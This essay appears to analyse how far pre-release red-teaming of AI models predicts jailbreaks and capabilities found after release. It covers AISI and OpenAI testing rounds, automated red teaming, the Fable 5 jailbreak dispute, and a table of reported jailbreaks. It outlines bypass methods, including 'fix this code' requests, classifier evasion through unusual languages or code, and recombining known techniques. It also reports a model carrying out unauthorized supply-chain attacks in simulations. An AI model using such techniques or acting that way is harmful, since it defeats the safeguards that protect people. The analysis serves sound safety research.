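OpenBSD also had time to improve because most of its code stayed the same. A newly trained model has new parameters, and years of searching its predecessor may reveal little about where the new model will fail. In this respect it resembles the new code in OpenBSD and Firefox, which did not become reliably safer over time. Developers can preserve some progress by reusing classifiers and training examples.

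Attacks seem to carry over more readily than repairs. An old attack works on a new version of a program if the faulty code is still there. A jailbreak can work even on a model with entirely different parameters, probably because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. Attackers can therefore start with existing jailbreaks, but testers can also try these before release, as one of Anthropic's partners did with 30 of them.

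The same input in the same conditions triggers most software flaws every time. Race conditions are an exception because they depend on the exact timing of events, but they made up only three of the 71 OpenBSD vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues could classify by type. A language model normally generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt many times and then comply. Suppose a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing only refusals, but if 10,000 users each try it once, about ten will succeed.

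Attacking conventional software also takes more skill than attacking a chatbot. Even after finding a usable vulnerability, the professionals in RAND's data needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit. Anyone who can type a sentence can try to jailbreak a chatbot, so a much larger share of its users can join the search. Many of them will only repeat what others have tried, and a universal jailbreak may still take an expert weeks to build.

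## What expert testers find before release

The asymmetry argument starts from the limits on people, time and access before release. Those limits would matter less if a few experts could find the important failures quickly, and they often can with jailbreaks. In the cases it has made public, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took between ten minutes and several hours to find a universal jailbreak. At least twice, OpenAI responded to such a discovery by changing its safeguards before it released the model.

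### A universal jailbreak in every system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had attacked. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. But some systems had begun to take longer to jailbreak. When AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier one and more than seven hours for the later one.

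These figures measure how long an expert red teamer worked before finding a single attack that made the model comply with a large share of harmful biological requests. Davies (2025) called this a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The metric counts only compliance, so it doesn't show whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could have used them.

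The comparison also leaves out earlier work by other people. The ten-minute attack was already public, so the expert only had to find and apply it, whereas the seven-hour attack was new. For an attacker who just wants something that works, the effort rose about 40-fold. But someone had also spent time inventing the public attack, so the total effort behind the two jailbreaks may have differed much less.

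Luck could also account for part of the difference. If each figure comes from one search, and jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, a measured ratio of 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.1 and 1,600. AISI's comparison is therefore fair evidence that safeguards improved, but poor evidence of a 40-fold improvement.

Seven hours is still less than a working day. If experts are 100 times as efficient as ordinary users, as in the earlier illustration, seven expert hours equal 700 user hours. The 12,000 people who spend an hour a week trying to get round the safeguards would together reach that total in about ten hours. However, 700 beginners who try for an hour each may all give up at the same early obstacle. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its expert did.

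### Where safeguards improved

Testers took longest to jailbreak models for biological misuse, because some companies had put their strongest defences there. These companies trained models further to resist attack, added classifiers, and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Much less changed in other areas. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

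A classifier built to recognize requests about pathogens won't catch requests for help with fraud. Biology is also easier to defend because the most dangerous requests have few harmless uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers. Cybersecurity is harder to defend because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-5.6*, defending a piece of code takes much of the same work as attacking it. AISI found that even in well-defended categories, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

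The time AISI needed to get past a model's safeguards also varied by company. For the same kind of request, one company's recent model might take half an hour and another's five hours. Open-weight models were among the easiest to attack, because anyone can easily undo their refusal training and run them without classifiers.

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker, who can get harmful answers past the classifier monitoring a model by using an unusual language or code that the model can process and the classifier can't. AISI concludes that safeguards improve when companies put effort into them.

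This unevenness explains why users often seem to refute a company's report that its model withstood expert attack, posting screenshots within days that show the model writing something vile. Davies notes that the report and the screenshots can both be accurate, since the experts may have tested biological misuse and the users something the company defended lightly. Such a screenshot is weak evidence that the experts overestimated the defences they tested.

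### Released after specific fixes

In 2026, AISI's results in cybersecurity were similar to its earlier ones in biology. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a universal jailbreak that AISI developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate campaigns with outside red teamers.

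OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI repaired the safeguards. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's ability. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

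Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most robust model so far. While preparing GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had fallen and adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judged that this only partly solved the problem. Because of testing, OpenAI knew of the decline before any customer could exploit it.

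AISI had predicted more universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model. If somebody had published one a week after the launch, the exact prompt would have been new to both organizations, but they already expected the model to have such a weakness. The jailbreak would have resulted from OpenAI's decision to accept the remaining risk, although many people would have concluded that the testers missed something. More testers might not have changed OpenAI's decision.

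In explaining why it released the model, OpenAI said it aims to make universal jailbreaks take a lot of time and resources to find. It also argued that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort required would rise rapidly for an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each step. This is a good reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks, but it is much less reassuring about the ones AISI found, which kept working through long tasks. OpenAI has to rely more on its other defences against those, such as watching for suspicious patterns across conversations and banning accounts. OpenAI also expected broad access to help defenders, because its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

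A hurried reader of the GPT-5.6 card could easily overestimate the model's safety, even though the pre-release finding was sound. OpenAI opens the card with the six most important things to know, including the intensity of the testing and the repair of reported jailbreaks. It mentions only much later that AISI succeeded in every round and expected further success.

Some jailbreaks found after launch will still be of a kind that no tester considered. To tell whether a new jailbreak is one of these, outsiders would have to compare it with the testers' reports. OpenAI keeps the full account of its safeguards private because the details could help attackers.

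Knowing how long testers took to find a jailbreak in each successive round would help show whether jailbreaks are running out. If the K/t law held and each repair completely removed the jailbreak it targeted, the average wait for the next discovery would grow in proportion to all the searching done so far. If the wait stayed the same, that would suggest that the supply of jailbreaks is very large or that attackers can get around the repairs with small changes. OpenAI reports only that AISI's jailbreaks often took hours and gives no figures for each round.

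### What testers have that users lack

An hour of a tester's time can be worth far more than an hour of a user's, partly because testers can work with safeguards switched off. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received several variants of the model. Some had the full safeguards, one lacked the biological classifiers, and one lacked both those classifiers and the model's own biological safeguards.

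SecureBio asked the variants for help evading biosecurity screening. Those with full safeguards always refused, but an early variant with the classifiers off rarely did, so the classifiers hid a weakness in the underlying model. A million users could have sent the same requests to the full product without noticing the weakness, but anyone who later bypassed the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test.

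Testers can study propensities in the same way. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt in simulated security evaluations if nothing intervened. Astra carried out unauthorized attacks, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model) or GPT-5.5. If left on, the classifiers might have blocked some of those attempts before AISI could see where they led.

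Testers may also know how the safeguards work. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies and the written reasoning of the AI system that decides whether to block an answer, and told AISI immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker sees only that an attempt failed, and has to guess which defence stopped it and how close it came to working. This access probably shortened AISI's search, so an equally skilled outsider might have needed much longer than the few hours AISI often took.

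Developers have the model's parameters, so they can watch its internal activity as it writes and calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. A customer has to send each version and see how the model responds. If the model is open-weight, attackers can do these calculations too.

Testers with a company's permission can keep attacking a model after hundreds of failures. A customer who does so may have their account reviewed or closed, or lose access to some of the model's abilities. Some testers also have experience from earlier launches. Four private organizations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI notes that many of those organizations' red teamers had built up knowledge of its models and safeguards.

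Nobody has published an estimate of how much each of these advantages helps. A developer could measure this by giving two equally skilled teams different access to the same model and comparing how long they take to find the same kind of jailbreak. The ratio of their times would give λ, the number of outsider hours that equal one insider hour, at least for that kind of jailbreak.

Testers with special access still have limited time. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. It received the updated versions intended for launch on November 6, a week before its final report and eleven days before the public release. The more a company repairs during testing, the less time testers have with the version the public will get. GPT-5.5 is an extreme case, since AISI never managed to verify its final configuration.

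### Automated red teaming

Companies can make up for the shortage of expert hours by having AI models attack the model being tested. The simplest method is to send it a fixed list of harmful prompts and count the failures. This is useful for checking that old jailbreaks no longer work, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but it can't build on a prompt that almost worked. Adaptive methods use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

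*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft Research. One model writes a test, the model under examination responds, and another model judges whether the response was a failure and how serious it was. The system stores the verdict and chooses a risk category and a strategy for the next round. The model that writes the tests receives recent results in that category, so it can build on an approach that nearly worked.

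The system has to divide a limited number of rounds between known weaknesses and areas it has barely examined. After a first pass over all the categories, it does this partly through Thompson sampling. It draws a random failure rate for each category from the range that the results so far make plausible, then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the model has failed three of ten tests in one category and passed both tests in another. The first category will usually get the next test, but two tests leave so much uncertainty that the second will sometimes draw the higher rate. Separate rules make the attacking model vary the setting, language and format of its prompts so that it doesn't keep rewording one successful prompt.

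This adaptive search found a higher rate of failures than replaying fixed prompts in three families of tests, including one for models that use tools. It did so for every model on which Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods. These rates can't predict how often customers will see failures, because the search is designed to focus on areas where the model is weak.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 AI chip. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards working, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with the same jailbreak.

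The fall to zero shows that OpenAI repaired the weakness this attack relied on. To show how hard the next jailbreak would be to find, OpenAI would also have to run a comparable search against the repaired system and report the best result.

OpenAI later used automated attackers to train GPT-6 Astra as well. This creates a risk that the model learns to resist only the attackers it trained against. To check, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had played no part in training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models should show some improvement on such tests, because attackers often develop the prompts against older models. Still, about one request in twelve got past Astra's refusal training, leaving the classifiers to stop it.

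### Whether computation can match the crowd

A developer can make as many attempts before release as a large crowd of users makes afterwards. If each attempt used a full hour of chip time, OpenAI's search would have made 700,000 attempts. The 12,000 weekly searchers in the earlier illustration would need about six weeks to make that many if each made ten attempts a week. The true number of attempts per chip-hour could be much higher or lower.

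Many attempts don't guarantee the right kind of attempt, as the old FFmpeg flaw showed. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that supported long tasks, while the best jailbreak from OpenAI's huge automated search succeeded on only a tenth of the benchmark before repairs. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI had detailed information about the safeguards and OpenAI doesn't say which repairs came before each round. But it suggests that skilled people were still finding approaches that the automated search had missed or had not led OpenAI to guard against.

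An automated search is also limited by what its designers specify. Before the Microsoft system runs, someone has to list the risks it will look for and the strategies it will use. The attacking model can invent new situations within those lists, but it will find an unlisted type of harm only by accident. The search is also limited by its judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the search records a success for the tested model and may move elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairs of attacker and judge led the search to different evidence. When other models reviewed the verdicts, they largely agreed on whether a test had failed but were less consistent about how serious the failure was.

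A billion users bring languages, jobs and purposes that no designer of an automated search would think to list, and they don't need a judge to recognize when an answer harms them. Automated search seems better suited to finding more attacks of a known type than to discovering new types. Developers can narrow the gap by adding each new technique that people find to the automated system, which can then try thousands of variations before the next release.

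Attackers can automate their searches too. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, 700,000 chip-hours would cost about $1 million, which a government or a large criminal group could afford. Attacking a company's public product on that scale would still be difficult. The attacker would also have to pay for the model's answers, would learn little from each blocked request, and would risk losing accounts by sending so many suspicious requests. An attacker could avoid much of this by practising on an open-weight model and trying only the most promising results on the product, since jailbreaks found on one model sometimes work on another with different parameters.

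Developers as well as users can search for jailbreaks after release. OpenAI planned to run its automated red teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 was in use, so that it could block new jailbreaks as it found them. Such testing may find some jailbreaks before attackers do.

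## Jailbreaks found after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within 48 hours, a well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users. The dispute that followed revealed far more detail than is usual about a jailbreak from a model's first week.

### The Fable 5 launch

Thousands of hours of red teaming before launch had produced no universal jailbreak, nor had over 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty for outsiders, although AISI had made progress towards one in its short testing window. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and costly to develop that it could stop attackers before they used them at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days. It expected people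 to find narrow jailbreaks.

The first public claim came from Pliny the Liberator, the online name of someone known for jailbreaking AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents together and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of these answers and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse but had not bypassed the classifiers, which are separate systems. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to produce dangerous material.

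Some of the confusion may have arisen because the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when a classifier flags a request. The product displays a notice when this happens, but a screenshot may not show it. Outsiders had only Pliny's posts and Anthropic's statements as evidence.

### The Amazon report

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a different bypass. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it produced patches when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, working by hand in several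 steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later that day. At least five other companies also called officials. According to Anthropic's account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at 1 p.m. on June 12 officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

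The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

### How serious the Amazon jailbreak was

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It then tried to reproduce Amazon's results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every leading model it tried, including its own.

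Moussouris agreed that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Moussouris says her fellow signers had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued these models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

Less of the government's case is public. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites an unnamed senior official who said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. The article also reported that the bypass gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

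The best on-the-record account came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says the center later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to believe that Amazon's simple request gave access to everything they were meant to block.

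The order is poor evidence of the jailbreak's severity because officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Fortune (2026) lists fears of unauthorized Chinese access among the reported motives.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only that Fable 5 did nothing special with the code in Amazon's report, which contained known or planted flaws. The same bypass might have produced more on code whose flaws only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could find. Someone could test this by using the bypass on code with flaws that weaker models miss and counting how many Fable 5 finds. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. By that reasoning, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the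 same hole in a weaker model's.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to Amazon's technique.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying to would only make the model less useful for defence. Her first prediction was wrong if blocking the technique counts as a fix, but her second was largely right. In July, Anthropic listed debugging and the repair of simple or already known vulnerabilities among the uses its classifiers are not meant to block.

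The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risks, but Fox Business reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Before release, testers had reported no universal jailbreak. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, so it didn't contradict that finding, and Anthropic could still say on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal one. But this was weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work in use, because the public had had the model for only about three and a half days.

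### Other launches in 2025 and 2026

Jailbreak reports for other models vary widely in scope and in the evidence behind them.

| Date | Model | Who reported it | Scope | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | NeuralTrust, a security firm, within two days of launch | Probably narrow | Only the firm's own report |
| August 2025 | New OpenAI models | Pliny, on the first day | Unclear | Only Pliny's own posts |
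| August 2025 | GPT-5 | NeuralTrust and two other security firms, Tenable and SPLX, within a day | Narrow | Two of the firms got similar results separately |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | One fixed prompt worked for many requests | Only FAR.AI's own tests |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Universal | FAR.AI's own tests, with transcripts sent to the developers |
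| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI searched but found no universal jailbreak | None found | AISI had found universal ones before release |

The GPT-5 launch most closely resembles Fable 5's. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the model underwent about 5,000 hours of red teaming before release. After release, NeuralTrust needed three messages to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail from GPT-5, and Tenable needed four. OpenAI replied that it was continually improving its safeguards but did not address either result.

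SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and gave it a security score of 2.4%. The score rose to 43.4% with a basic safety prompt. The lower score is for the model with no added instructions. Many customers would never use it in that form, since companies usually add their own instructions when they build a product.

GPT-5 had more serious weaknesses than a recipe for a petrol bomb would have revealed. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks.

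Pliny's claims are harder to judge. Dataconomy (2025) credits Pliny with jailbreaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. That record makes a new claim plausible, but a screenshot doesn't show how often the prompt works, how many subjects it covers or whether the answers are correct. Other people can repeat a claim without testing it. Security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) states flatly that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

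Named researchers can publish enough detail for readers to judge a result. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models for FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They broke known jailbreaks into 67 basic techniques and recombined them, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with expert guidance. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

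Sixty-three of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With expert guidance, the numbers rose to 385 and 231 out of 500. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker using their random method would spend an average of $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the likely cost for those two models at more than $14,000, if the method can generate such a jailbreak at all.

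Finding no universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 random combinations does not rule them out. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, at 95% confidence. That would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, many of them close variants of one another. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. AISI's experts, who could adapt their attacks, had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

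### Why jailbreaks appear so quickly

Attackers usually build on earlier work. In late June 2025, more than a month before GPT-5 came out, NeuralTrust introduced the main technique it later used on the model, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). The technique reportedly also worked on Grok 4 and Google's Gemini. Pliny likewise reused an approach from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's newer models. The time between a model's launch and a first-day jailbreak therefore leaves out most of the work behind the jailbreak.

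Timm and colleagues found that a jailbreak's underlying technique carries over better than its exact prompt. Developers often block a prompt once it has circulated widely, so the researchers wrote new versions of published methods instead of copying them. Such blocking may help explain why one of Anthropic's partners got no harmful cyber help from Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreak techniques, each tried in a single message. To learn how well a model will resist its users' jailbreaks, testers should try new combinations of old techniques as well as the old prompts.

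Old jailbreaks stop working as safeguards improve. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests for them, runs its collection of known attacks on each new model. The company reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that 130 of these attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because the model was withdrawn, so the true number for that model is probably higher. Hall doesn't describe what the 11 unlocked, and they may all have been minor.

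Users searching for jailbreaks save even more time by sharing them. Pliny keeps a public collection on GitHub, a site for sharing code. FAR.AI says anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. A person with no talent for inventing attacks can therefore test dozens on launch day, and a more skilled person can combine two that almost work.

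People also come across jailbreaks while working on something else. In September 2025, a researcher was building monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave in secret. To get training examples, the researcher wrote a prompt that made models produce realistic records of such misbehaviour, then wondered whether a criminal could reuse the prompt. After two or three hours of small changes, it was a reliable jailbreak for one model. Within about three days, it had worked on three of the four leading models tried, with no adjustment for any of them.

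The prompt was a universal jailbreak that worked on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests. The researcher learned only afterwards that other people had already described every technique in it. Pliny separately used a similar approach against GPT-5.2. When the researcher later tried the prompt on 23 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with all 179 forbidden requests, while newer Anthropic models gave no fully harmful answers.

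Testers trying to attack a model might never have written such a prompt, because its useful features came from solving an unrelated problem. Narrow jailbreaks can arise from even more ordinary work. A programmer who asks a model to fix some code, as Amazon's researchers did, may get past a safeguard without noticing it.

### What a first-day jailbreak is evidence of

The wait for the first jailbreak depends mostly on the easiest flaw. Suppose a model has a trivial flaw that takes 100 hours of searching to find on average, and a dangerous one that takes a million. If users search for 12,000 hours a week, as in the earlier illustration, they will find the trivial flaw after about an hour and a half on average, and the dangerous one after about 83 weeks. A second model with only the trivial flaw would be jailbroken about as soon as the first.

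A first-day jailbreak shows that some flaw was easy to find, but the most serious flaws may still be rare or absent. If people announce a jailbreak for almost every major model within days, those announcements do little to distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. People claimed to have jailbroken both Grok 4 and Fable 5 within about two days of release. But FAR.AI's estimates for Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 in July 2026 differed by a factor of more than 200, and only a systematic search revealed that difference.

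A jailbreak found quickly can still be harmful. Somebody with FAR.AI's method could have found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 very quickly, and the accidental discovery of September 2025 took an afternoon. Whether an early jailbreak undermines a system card depends on how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how reliably it works, and whether the answers give an attacker anything that weaker models would not. Anthropic's proposed severity scale covers similar questions.

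### Which attempts become public

People post their successful jailbreaks and seldom mention their failed attempts. Suppose 1,000 people attack a new model, and each has a 0.5% chance of getting something worth posting. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The public will see about five successes and hear little from the other 995 people, so the model will look much easier to jailbreak than it seemed to nearly everyone who tried.

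Publicity can increase this bias. A security firm that jailbreaks a famous model in its first week gets free advertising, while a failed attempt is unlikely to make headlines. Even a careful count of successes can be hard to interpret without the total number of jailbreaks tried. Hall reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 but doesn't say how many 0DIN tried. The results from FAR.AI and Anthropic's partner are more useful because they include failed attempts.

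The public record also leaves out some of the worst jailbreaks, which makes models look safer than they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A conscientious researcher who can't reach the right people may stay silent rather than publish something dangerous. The researcher who found the universal jailbreak in September 2025 began contacting companies that month, waited most of a year before describing it publicly, and never released the prompt. A criminal would have a stronger reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, because publishing it would help the developer block it.

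## Capabilities discovered after release

Jailbreaks unlock abilities that a developer tried to block. Users also find that a model can do more than its testers measured on tasks that no safeguard blocks. This matters most when a developer released the model with light safeguards because it judged the model too weak to be dangerous.

### What counts as an elicitation gain

A test score depends on the model M, the set of tasks T and the elicitation method E, which covers the prompts, the tools and the amount of computation the model can use. If somebody replaces an old method E₁ with a better one, E₂, then:

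elicitation gain = score(M, E₂, T) − score(M, E₁, T)

The model (M) and the tasks (T) must be the same in both terms. When a developer trains a new model and it scores higher, M has changed, so the rise is not evidence that testers underestimated the old model. When users find that a model is good at something nobody had tested, T has changed. The original scores may all have been correct, but they didn't cover that task. A jailbreak gives people access to an ability that testers may already have measured correctly with the safeguards off.

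Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) is a borderline case. It changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking it produces a new M. But according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Testers who want to know what users could achieve should therefore include it, at least if users will be able to fine-tune the model.

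### Step-by-step prompting

About two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that a model solved many more math problems when "Let's think step by step" was placed before each of its answers. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. The method took almost no effort, and anyone who had heard of it could use it. The model was a later relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the original GPT-3 had the same hidden ability in 2020.

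*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for a better sentence, which added much less, raising the scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. By then there was little room for improvement on MultiArith but plenty on GSM8K. As with bugs of varying difficulty, the easiest large gain may come first, and further search of the same kind may then find little until someone invents a different kind of method.

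A gain of 20 percentage points can be trivial on one test and enormous on another. To compare gains across tests, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 50%, and a model trained with five times the computation scores 60%. A prompt that raises the original model's score to 60% then has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

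Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organizes a model's work), choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. They ran no experiments of their own, and published results probably over-represent methods that worked. Different methods also help with different tasks, so a method that matches a twentyfold increase on one benchmark doesn't make a model as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the computation.

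### Outside scaffolds on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks with tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI models. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few examples of how a grid of colours changes, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that two days later a company called Poetiq announced much better results with its own scaffold. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified the Gemini result, but the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 with the scaffold come from Poetiq.

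| Model | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, at $0.81 a puzzle | 54%, at $31 a puzzle |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6%, at $2.20 a puzzle | Close to Gemini's 54%, at about $60 a puzzle |

The scaffold multiplied the cost of using Gemini by 38, but extra spending doesn't explain the whole gain. Google's own slower and more expensive system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16 a puzzle. Poetiq's software is what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop. The model proposes a solution, the software checks it, and the model uses the result to try again. ARC puzzles suit this approach because each one comes with solved examples to check against.

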